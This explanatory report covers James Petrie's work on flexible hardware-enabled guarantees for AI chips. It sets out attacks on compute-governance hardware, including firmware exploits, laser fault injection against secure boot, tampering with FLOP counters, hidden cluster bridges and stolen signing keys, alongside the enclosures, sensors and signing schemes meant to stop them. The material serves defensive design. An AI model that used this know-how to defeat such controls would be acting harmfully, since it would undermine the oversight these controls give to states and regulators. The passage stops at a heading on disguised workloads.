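# The flexHEG threat model in James Petrie's work: tampering, firmware attacks and secure enclosures

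## What flexHEG is meant to guarantee and who might attack it

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed addition to AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. With flexHEG, a chip's owner could prove a claim about what the chip has done, or accept a rule that the chip would then enforce on everything it runs, while keeping the model, data and code private. For instance, a company could show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. The main intended users are states. Rival governments hesitate to restrain their own AI industries while they cannot check on one another, and they have no inspector they would all let into their data centres. FlexHEG would do the checking on the chip itself, so the hardware has to resist attacks by its owners.

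The original flexHEG concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, has led most of the writing since. He is Compute Security and Governance Lead at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as a research affiliate. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple published a first design in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). Ammann was also at ARIA, and Aarne was at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. ARIA then commissioned a fuller three-part report, dated April 2025. The same four people wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Petrie and Aarne alone wrote the threat model, which is Appendix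 B of the second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), although the main text once calls it "Appendix A". The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Aarne and Petrie, covers treaties.

### Proving the past and binding the future

The hardware has two components. A guarantee processor (called the secure processor in the 2024 report), small enough for outsiders to audit, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them from probing and alteration. When a check succeeds, the guarantee processor signs a certificate with a key held in the hardware. The recipient learns little beyond the fact that the certified claim is true. Devices can also combine their claims, so thousands of chips working on one training run could produce a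 single statement about the total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps.

What the owner gives up depends on the configuration. In a verification-only system, the guarantee processor doesn't block any work. The owner produces certificates when a government or treaty partner asks for them, and if it refuses, it faces what Aarne and Petrie call non-technical punishment, which is imposed from outside the chip. In an enforcement system, the guarantee processor itself blocks work that breaks the rules. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of enforcement. A ruleset binds every user equally and predictably, whereas a discretionary mechanism lets some authority restrict particular devices largely as it pleases, up to shutting them down. Enforcement can be backed by an operating licence, where the AI chip stops working unless it has recently received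 a signed licence. The licence can require the current version of the rules, so an owner cannot escape an update by ignoring it.

The two configurations need different enclosures. A verified claim is about past use, so a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of a breach afterwards, can be enough. If an owner opens it and falsifies the record, and an inspector later finds the damage, the owner faces whatever penalty the law or treaty provides. A promise about future use is harder to protect. A state that publicly leaves a treaty could cut its devices open, disconnect the guarantee processors and keep using the chips. Inspectors who found the broken enclosures would learn only what the state had already announced. Petrie and Aarne conclude that enforcement needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which senses the breach and permanently disables the AI chip before the attacker reaches the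 guarantee logic or the secret keys. Without one, the promise is not credible, because an owner with the right tools could cancel it later.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a design that responded to any break-in by wiping the secrets and permanently disabling the chip. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep the wiping but make permanent disablement optional.

### Attackers who hide and attackers who do not

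Behind this difference lies a distinction between two kinds of attacker. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection. An overt adversary breaks them openly. Petrie and Aarne take the idea of the covert developer from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report that Aarne co-wrote and that sorts the settings for such chips into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The 2026 working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which proposes a rival verification system, traces the concept to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and gives the condition for deterrence. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, a covert adversary holds back when

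*p* × *C* > *G*.

A covert adversary is much easier to defend against than an overt one, because a single detection defeats it, while an overt adversary can keep attacking until one method works. Random inspection can provide that detection. If inspectors examine a fraction *s* of all devices and always recognise tampering, their chance of finding at least one of *n* tampered devices is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie apply the same arithmetic to sampling new devices at the factory. With 1% of devices inspected, an owner who has tampered with 100 devices has a 63% chance of exposure, compared with 1% for an owner who has tampered with only one. Inspection is therefore a strong deterrent to mass cheating but a weak one when the attacker needs only a single device.

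The deterrence condition also assumes that a detected anomaly counts as detected cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a failed check might come from fraud, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that misjudged an odd case. If cheaters can plausibly blame a malfunction, *p* × *C* shrinks, but if the other side treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. A covert attacker can also rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the methods that have proved reliable, which makes the one-slip rule a little less harsh in practice.

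### Six kinds of attack

Petrie and Aarne list six ways to get round the guarantees.

1. Firmware flaws. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's basic functions. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let the attacker take control of the processor.
2. Misspecified rules. Here the code works exactly as written and the rule is badly drawn. A developer might rearrange a training run so that the guarantee processor classifies it as some permitted kind of work.
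3. Physical tampering. The attacker images the circuits with laboratory equipment made for finding faults in chips, then makes a precise change, such as resetting the counter that records how many FLOP the chip has performed.
4. Backdoors from design or manufacture. Somebody in the design team or the factory builds in a hidden weakness, say a secret command that switches off the checks, and uses it once the devices are in service.
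5. Secret changes to clusters. A cluster is a group of chips linked to work on one job. An owner might declare two separate clusters, each below a size limit, and join them with an undeclared bridge device.
6. Attacks on the authorisation infrastructure. The attacker leaves the devices alone and goes after the systems that approve licences and updates, for example by stealing the signing keys.

The last kind has two forms with opposite effects. In a later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) describes building thousands of small licence checks into each AI chip. He notes that someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited valid licences, while someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them.

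The enclosure is meant to stop physical tampering. A perfect enclosure would not fix a badly written rule or stop someone from using a stolen signing key, and it could seal in a backdoor added at the factory. The list also omits the simplest evasion, which is to use chips without flexHEG. A state could make such chips in secret or stockpile ones it obtained legally. Aarne and Petrie leave that threat to chip registries and factory oversight, so even a sound device would protect an agreement only as part of a wider system of controls.

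### Four settings

Which attacks are likely depends on who holds the chips and what they want. Petrie and Aarne work through four cases.

| Setting | Adversary | Access and staff | Defence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company, covert | Its own data centres or a cloud provider's; a few trusted employees | Tamper evidence and random inspections |
| Treaty verification | State, covert | Holds the chips and may have helped design the device; perhaps hundreds of specialists | Tamper evidence, inspections, intelligence work and joint scrutiny of the design |
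| Treaty enforcement | State, covert or overt | Unrestricted possession; perhaps thousands of experts | Tamper response that disables the chip |
| Protection of model weights | Outsiders and rogue staff | A way into a data centre; one device may be enough | Tamper response that erases keys and data |

Under domestic regulation, the adversary is an AI developer that wants to break a rule without losing its business. It either manages the data centre and has physical access to the chips, or rents them through a cloud provider and accesses them remotely. Each extra person involved could become a whistleblower, so Petrie and Aarne expect the developer to rely on only a small number of trusted employees. Random inspections mean that any physical tampering must be hard to see or confined to a few devices that the company could plausibly report as lost. These pressures push the company towards methods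 it can explain away, such as using a firmware flaw that would look accidental if discovered, or an ambiguity in the wording of a rule.

The cited precedent is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in technical modifications that let vehicles pass emissions tests they should have failed. The case is better evidence that companies will cheat on technical tests than that whistleblowers will stop them. The group was larger than a small trusted circle, yet the secret lasted long enough for the cars to reach the road.

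When flexHEG verifies a treaty, the states that signed it become the potential attackers. Petrie and Aarne assume these states would attack covertly, because a state that meant to defy the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify. The need for secrecy limits a state much less than a company. A state's security services already run covert operations, so it might assign hundreds of specialists to the work. It may also have helped to design the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the enclosure design towards a weakness to one type of laser attack, or that builds an exploitable electrical coupling into the interlock, the component through which data enters and leaves the AI chip. They concede that such weaknesses "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against".

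Other states are mostly what still constrains a state. Randomised inspections and tamper-evident packaging raise its risk of exposure. Aarne and Petrie also expect rival intelligence agencies to watch AI researchers for signs of a secret project and to search satellite images for unexplained new buildings. They argue for publishing how the oversight of production works, because secrecy would do little good when the main attackers are participating states that already know the details.

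Treaty enforcement is the hardest case. The state may cheat covertly, or it may renounce its commitments and attack the devices openly. In an open attack, whistleblowers and inspectors offer much less protection, and the state can assign thousands of technical experts to look for a flaw. If they find one in the guarantee logic, they may be able to exploit it across every chip the country owns. If the flaw is physical, they can set up a production line to disable the devices one by one, limited by how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could also resume making chips without flexHEG, though this would be slower.

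Enforcement also creates a risk for the chip's owner, because a device that can stop an AI chip is an attractive place to hide a means of sabotage. Petrie and Aarne describe a state that plants a shutdown triggered by a signal or timer, or that introduces small, unpredictable errors to slow a rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware interfered with Iran's nuclear programme. Partly for this reason, the design in the overview keeps the tamper response self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

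In the fourth setting, the owner is on the defender's side. The aim is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from outside attackers and rogue employees. Petrie and Aarne mention data centres that serve finished models to users, and staff inside training facilities, as likely points of attack. Random inspection works worst in this setting because a thief may need to defeat only one device to copy the weights. Evidence of tampering also comes too late, because nobody can recall a copied file. The enclosure therefore has to erase the keys and data as soon as it is breached, but it need not destroy the chip.

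Petrie has since added an attacker who falls between these cases. In the off-switch paper, his primary threat is a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The "ambitious" case is now a state that attacks openly, perhaps with inside knowledge of the chip's design or of unpublished weaknesses in its cryptography. CNAS said in 2024 that tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Tamper evidence would do little to deter the billion-dollar project, even though the project is covert, because its chips may be stolen and kept in a building that no inspector knows about.

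## How the enclosure would reveal or respond to physical tampering

The simplest way to protect a flexHEG device is to make sure nobody can open it without leaving a mark. Petrie and Aarne would use tools from nuclear monitoring, namely tamper-evident seals and continuous video surveillance, which data centres typically already have. A tamper-evident enclosure is the first project on their development roadmap. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something deployable within one to three years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because companies will probably develop it anyway to protect model weights.

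### Seals, cameras and inspections

Petrie and Aarne cite *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Roger Johnston and two colleagues, which found that attackers can defeat many seals. They argue that someone with the right tools might open and reseal one device convincingly, but that doing the same to a large share of the chips in a data centre, on camera, would probably attract attention. They also suggest layering several kinds of seal and sensor, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them on every device.

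Random inspection puts a number on the risk. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an owner has altered 1% of its chips and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If inspection always exposes an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Three hundred inspections would work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to spot checks on a data centre's recorded network traffic, and point out that the result doesn't depend on the total volume.

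This result depends heavily on the assumption that inspection always works. If inspectors miss nine out of ten forged seals, the same 300 inspections have only a 26% chance of detecting any tampering.

Inspections also require giving up some privacy. Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that enforced the rules by itself, so that no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues drop this goal for early versions. They don't think anyone could justify that much trust in hardware that isn't yet widely used, so occasional inspections are probably unavoidable, and inspectors need a registry of owners and locations.

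The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives a more optimistic estimate for cheap defences in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. The proposal combines inexpensive enclosures, sensors, signal jamming and unannounced hardware inspections inside a guarded building. The author expects that the defender could have the advantage there against a covert adversary. However, the defences are meant only to hold secret data leaks to a few kilobits per second, which is a narrower goal than flexHEG's. The estimate is also an informed guess based on a three-week research sprint.

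### Drawing a key from the enclosure wall

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from the unique physical properties of an object. Designers usually build PUFs from components inside a chip, such as memory cells, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using the enclosure itself. A conductive mesh runs through the enclosure wall, and a circuit inside measures its electrical properties and computes the key from them. If someone cuts through the wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer recover its key. It then cannot decrypt its data or sign attestations, the certificates others use to verify what the device is or has done.

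This works without a battery. The device doesn't have to store the key while it is switched off, so no sensor needs power to protect it. Opening the device while it is off still destroys the key.

A running device is harder to protect. Generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds, so a fast attack could succeed before the PUF detects the damage. The key is also exposed while in use, because it travels along data buses and sits in registers, where an attacker might read it with microprobes or a laser. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, which avoids reading out the same secret repeatedly, but this doesn't help much with stored data because the device needs the same key each time it decrypts the same file. Petrie and Aarne also suggest laying out the enclosure so that no tool can reach the sensitive wires without first destroying the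 mesh.

A PUF enclosure is better suited to verification than to enforcing a commitment that a state might later want to break. Losing a key disables an AI chip only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks, such as its firmware or the tuned settings it runs on. A sophisticated attacker would need to obtain a working copy of that firmware only once to revive every device it had opened, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

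### Sensing a breach and disabling the chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure can sense a breach by measuring the capacitance (the amount of charge held at a given voltage) of a winding conductor embedded in its walls. It can also measure the electrical resistance of a mesh. Drilling or cutting changes the reading and sets off the alarm.

An alternative is to detect tampering by radio. Staat and colleagues' *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system in which a transmitter sends a signal through the inside of the enclosure and a receiver measures what arrives. This measurement serves as a fingerprint of the space, and a large deviation from the stored reference triggers the alarm. The system would suit air-cooled chips, because the walls could be made from metallised foam that lets air through but gives tools no straight path inside. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype's detection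 tests have used only metallic probes.

The radio method has another weakness against state attackers. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) notes that the original proposal assumed attackers could not predict how their tampering would alter the signal. A determined attacker might build or simulate a replica of the enclosure and practise on it. The signal also has to reach every part of the interior, because a tool in a spot it misses would leave the fingerprint unchanged.

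Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Several of these sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that disabling one doesn't disable the system.

Detecting and responding to tampering requires electricity, even when the device is unplugged. A battery can sit inside the enclosure, or outside it if space is short or someone will have to replace it. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power also triggers the response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo from the same month, suggests a circuit that uses power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, which then fires when the power runs out. The memo also proposes supplying power during shipment,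 as hauliers do for refrigerated goods.

If erasing keys and data is a sufficient response, operators still need to know that it has happened, or they might put a compromised chip back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that any device that stops sending it be investigated. If the response must permanently disable the AI chip, the options differ mainly in how late in production they can be added.

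| Method | Effect on the AI chip | Retrofitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the boot memory | Removes code that the chip needs to start | Possible; a makeshift for early systems |
| Capacitor discharge | Damages critical circuits with excess voltage | Possible; the main chip stays the same |
| Antifuses | Permanently change bits that the chip's circuits depend on | Not possible; needs a new chip design |
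| Nanothermite | Destroys critical parts with intense heat | Possible during packaging, with no change to the chip design |

Wiping the boot memory has the same flaw as the PUF, since an attacker with a copy of the code could presumably put it back. Capacitors look like the most practical choice for existing designs. They charge during normal operation and release their energy into the chip when the alarm goes off.

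Antifuses would disable the chip more thoroughly. An antifuse starts out disconnected, and a high voltage permanently connects it. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 design spreads thousands or millions of them through the chip. When nearby capacitors set the antifuses, components such as the multiplication circuits stop working. Standard factories could make them, and burying them far from the chip's surface would make them harder to reach. In 2024 it was an open question whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool that can edit circuits at very small scales, could repair them quickly. If so, the antifuses would disable the chip only temporarily.

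Destroying the chip with nanothermite, which burns very fast and hot, makes it certain that the chip no longer works and may make its design harder to copy. Including nanothermite also complicates manufacturing, and a badly designed version could be dangerous.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported attempts to destroy an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre chip, with small commercial explosives in place of nanothermite. Four of the eight set-ups clearly destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip came loose or survived, or the outcome was unclear. The speaker described the approach as ready for immediate deployment, but the tests needed permits and licensed staff, and a container to make the product safe to ship and handle was still future work. The tests did not include an enclosure or tamper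 sensors.

### False alarms and deliberate triggering

If the enclosure responds to tampering by ruining the chip, every false alarm is expensive. In a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips whose sensors misfire once per 1,000 chip-years, the owner would lose 100 chips a year. If the response only erases keys, the owner can set the device up again, provided someone can first establish that the alarm was false. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues made a tolerable false-alarm rate a design goal but gave no figure. They also warned that the high temperatures inside AI chips might change how the sensors need to be calibrated.

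An attacker could also try to trigger the tamper response deliberately across a whole fleet of chips. The guarantee processor would be the obvious target because it runs complex code and accepts updates, which exposes it to firmware flaws and stolen signing keys. Since the response circuit is separate, an attacker who takes control of the processor might still block work or falsify certificates, but could not make the chips self-destruct.

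Even with separation, a saboteur might be able to trigger the tamper response in many devices without touching their software. The enclosure reacts to heat and, in the 2024 design, to loss of battery power, so the saboteur could disrupt the cooling or cut the electricity for longer than the batteries last. Wider sensor tolerances and bigger batteries would help, but wider tolerances would also make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection.

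### Heat, repairs and the size of the enclosure

The enclosure has to keep tools out while letting a great deal of heat escape. One option is to put the wall between the chip and its cooler. Petrie and colleagues worked out what this would mean for a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm² behind 2 cm of solid copper. The temperature difference across a wall is

Δ*T* = *qL*/*k*,

where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* the thickness and *k* the thermal conductivity of the material. For copper, this comes to about 42 °C, so with the outside of the wall at 20 °C the chip would run at 62 °C.

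Newer chips give off more heat, up to 1,200 W for Nvidia's B200. Over the same 820 mm², the temperature difference across the wall would rise to about 73 °C and the chip would reach 93 °C. The B200 spreads its heat over two large pieces of silicon, though, and doubling the area to 1,640 mm² would reduce the difference to about 36 °C. Thickness matters just as much. With 2 mm of copper, the difference would be only 7 °C at 1,200 W over 820 mm². But a thin wall leaves little room for a mesh, and the insulation around the mesh would conduct heat far worse than copper does. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a wall in this position has to be both very thin and very conductive.

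Alternatively, the cooler can go inside the enclosure. Air could flow through the metallised foam, with radio sensing used to check that nobody has reshaped the foam. In liquid-cooled systems, pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar protective layer. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so no pipe would lead from the outside to the chip.

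Repairs cause another conflict, because AI hardware breaks often and a secure enclosure should ideally never be opened once it is sealed. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would be interrupted about every 26 days. This overstates the need for repairs, since some interruptions had nothing to do with hardware and others may have needed only a restart. Even so, a rack that nobody can open for several years looks hard to run.

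With one chip per enclosure, as in the 2024 design, technicians could replace a faulty unit much as they do now. Larger enclosures would need spare chips inside to keep the system running if a few failed. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. If technicians do have to open an enclosure, the maintenance procedure must prevent anyone from disguising tampering as a repair.

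Engineers could build a larger enclosure to the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, which is faster than fitting a wall around each new chip. But a bigger surface leaves more room for flaws, and an attacker who defeats one rack-sized enclosure gains dozens of chips. A chip-sized enclosure could be installed early in the supply chain, and tampering with it would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. Petrie and Aarne favour putting a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one, which would make it difficult to bring such equipment near the chip.

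The enclosure's size also determines which data needs encryption. An enclosure around a whole rack already protects the links inside it, but any data that leaves a chip-sized enclosure can be intercepted. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all traffic over the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power. Nvidia has since built in much of this encryption. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection across its 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. This weakens one argument for enclosing the whole rack, although encrypting the links doesn't stop someone from altering the chip itself.

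An enclosure can be as large as a whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for protecting models from foreign states, with strictly separated zones and data links that can physically carry traffic in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build them today with proven technology. Such a building suits an owner who is defending the models, but if the owner is the one suspected of tampering, it helps only if someone else controls access.

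### What engineers have built and tested

Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. They are certified under the US standard FIPS 140, whose highest rating for physical security is level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level as of April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but neither company has published much about how the protections work, so the lack of public breaks may partly reflect how little outsiders know. Such secrecy would be awkward for flexHEG, which is supposed to be open to auditors from every side.

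Petrie and Aarne mention an older IBM product, the 4758, as a counterexample to the clean record. Cambridge researchers extracted its keys by exploiting a weakness in its software, without having to open the casing. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether the casing would have resisted physical tampering, but it shows that a top-rated enclosure cannot make up for flawed code inside it.

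Certification for a cryptographic card doesn't carry over to an AI chip, which produces far more heat and has more connections, which are also more delicate. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues identified no applicable standard for tamper protection on AI chips and proposed that governments help develop one.

People who want to protect model weights increasingly want hardware that resists physical tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect models even under physical attack, along with shielded rack enclosures. But *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists a tamper-proof module for storing and running model weights as something that needs to be developed.

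At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a job advert on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but gave no test results. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2026 work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted outside experts to attack a complete enclosure under realistic data-centre conditions before anyone relied on it. Neither the TamperSec advert nor the Las Vegas experiments provide such a test.

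## How the guarantee processor would resist firmware attacks, false data and backdoors

The owner of a flexHEG device can try to cheat without opening the enclosure, either by getting the guarantee processor to run altered firmware or by feeding false information to unaltered firmware. A state that helped build the device may also have left a weakness in it.

### Keeping altered firmware off the device

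The basic defence is secure boot. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a private key, and at start-up the device uses the matching public key to check the signature before running the firmware. If anyone has changed the firmware, the check fails.

An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so devices also need rollback protection. A counter in secure memory, which can only increase, holds the lowest version number the device will accept. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that if an owner never updates, the counter never increases and one flawed release stays exploitable indefinitely.

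An attacker with access to the hardware can also use fault injection, which means disturbing the chip with a voltage glitch or a laser while it checks the signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Petrie and Aarne cite a public hacking challenge in which an entrant used a low-cost laser to defeat the secure boot of the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor.

The guarantee processor could repeat important checks, in sequence or in parallel, and stop if the answers differ, so an attacker would have to cause the same fault several times. Glitch detectors would supplement the sensors in the enclosure. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and follow the majority result. Petrie and Aarne call this "¾ voting", but they must mean two out of three, and the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues gives ⅔.

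Voting protects against a fault in one processor or a backdoor from one manufacturer, but not against a firmware bug, because all three processors would run the same code and produce the same wrong answer. To guard against such bugs, Petrie and colleagues rely on a simple, open design, outside testing and perhaps formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

### Licences that need only a firmware update

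Petrie's 2024 paper describes how firmware could restrict existing chips without a guarantee processor or enclosure. The manufacturer would issue a firmware update that stops an AI chip from working without a licence from a regulator. Each licence would apply to one chip, have its own number and allow a fixed count of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

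An owner might try to reuse a licence by restoring the chip's memory to its state before the licence was used. To prevent this, the chip has to record used licences in memory that cannot be restored to an earlier state. The fuses that hold the firmware version counter would work, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free. If each licence lasted a week and used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Longer licences would make the bits last longer, but would also let a stolen chip run for longer. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random request at each start-up for the regulator to sign, which would remove the need for a record. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests asking for proof that they have used the earlier ones.

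Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and Petrie thought the scheme could be running within a year. He accepted that it would be vulnerable to physical attack, but expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly want firmware controls to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. FlexHEG could keep the same signed licences but have the guarantee processor check them. It could also examine what the chip is doing, whereas Petrie's scheme only measures how long it runs.

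Recent attacks on confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data private even from a machine's operator, make the enclosure look more necessary. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers using equipment costing under $1,000 had read a server's memory traffic, extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and used them to bypass Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Petrie and Aarne had suggested confidential computing as a quick first step towards verification, but warned that it would probably fail against sophisticated attackers with physical access.

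### Who can change the rules

FlexHEG devices have to accept new rules after installation, so the update process is a target. A consumer device needs only the manufacturer's signature, but Petrie and Aarne would require signatures from *k* of *n* named parties. The device would install an update only if it had valid signatures from at least *k* different parties on its list. With a threshold of three out of five, a thief would need three keys. But an update can also change the list and the threshold, so a thief who obtained enough keys even once could lock out the legitimate signers.

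States will also care about who can block an update. A state needs more than *n* − *k* of the votes to have a veto. Aarne and Petrie write "at least" *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If an update needs four votes out of five, for example, a state with one vote can't block it. They expect major states to insist on a veto, and in their basic configuration every approver has to sign each rule change.

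Owners could ignore an update they disliked, so each version of the firmware would expire, perhaps after one month at first and later after three. A shorter lifetime closes known flaws sooner but makes more work for operators. A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, could reduce that work by delivering licences to an isolated data centre without letting anything out. The device also needs a reliable clock, because if it counted processor cycles instead, an owner could leave the chip idle and save up its remaining time.

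Expiry would stop every device if the approvers failed to agree on the next version. A state that had secretly defeated the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, possibly just one, extend the life of the current version.

That makes a single stolen key more valuable. A thief could use it to keep an old, flawed version in use, though not to write new rules. An approver could also keep an old version in use deliberately, by signing a stricter update in public and an extension of the old one in secret for its own data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, or keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign conflicting versions.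 They leave the details to further research. Alternatively, expired devices could fall back to a permanent set of basic restrictions, but nobody could fix a security flaw in those restrictions without the owner's cooperation.

These defences depend on signatures that nobody can forge. Petrie and Aarne want signature schemes that withstand quantum computers, but choosing one has become harder since they wrote. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain problems involving structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the main US post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. On 3 December NIST (2026), which sets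 the US standards, published a statement on the implications of recent research on cryptographic security. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, and said that these do not affect the post-quantum standards.

The older schemes therefore look like a poor choice for long-lived hardware. CIRG thinks the lattice attack will probably improve, and recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. This advice is especially relevant to flexHEG because *k*-of-*n* approval adds no protection if all the signers use the same broken scheme. Replacing a scheme may also be difficult because the code that checks the first signature at start-up is usually permanent, so designers would have to include the alternatives from the beginning.

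### Checking what the AI chip is really doing

Some of the easiest places to put a guarantee processor would give it unreliable information. A server's management module is simple to replace and already measures power use, but the AI chip's data does not pass through it, so the module depends on readings from other components, which an attacker could falsify. Petrie and Aarne have the same concern about reading the AI chip's memory over PCIe, a standard connection inside servers, because the data may pass through several components. Power use is harder to fake without physical changes. Comparing several kinds of measurement would also help, since an attacker would have to keep them all consistent.

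The preferred solution is an interlock, which lets the guarantee processor inspect the AI chip's data directly and block it if necessary, without trusting the chip's internal workings. The processor can also monitor how chips work together, which matters because each chip in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne think the best candidate is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects chips to the wider data-centre network. But the 72 AI chips in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, which bypasses the NIC. An interlock at the NIC could monitor traffic between racks, but to find out what happened within a rack, it would have to read the chips' memory over PCIe, and an attacker might falsify the data sent that way. One question for their proposed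 research project is how much an attacker could hide by doing this.

Data also needs protection as it moves between devices. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up its approved recipients' public keys in a table, creates a random session key and sends each recipient an encrypted copy. An undeclared device, such as a hidden bridge between two clusters, would not receive a key. An attacker could also target the lookup table, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table for others to compare.

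To save work, each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who compromises a single device therefore gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can read those devices' transmissions or forge new ones. Senders could make forgery harder by occasionally using their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent, but the attacker could still read the traffic.

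The 3% estimate for encrypting an H100's fast links assumes 75 operations per byte on a chip that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Petrie and Aarne apply the same method to the H100's other connections.

| Connection | Data rate | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink to other chips | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

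The printed PCIe calculation mistakenly uses 3,000 GB/s, but 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s. These figures are rough, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently.

If encrypting everything is too demanding, devices could authenticate a secret, random selection of data blocks and attach dummy signatures to the rest. The traffic would no longer be private, and an attacker who changed only one block would probably escape detection. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those containing FLOP counts.

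### Disguised workloads

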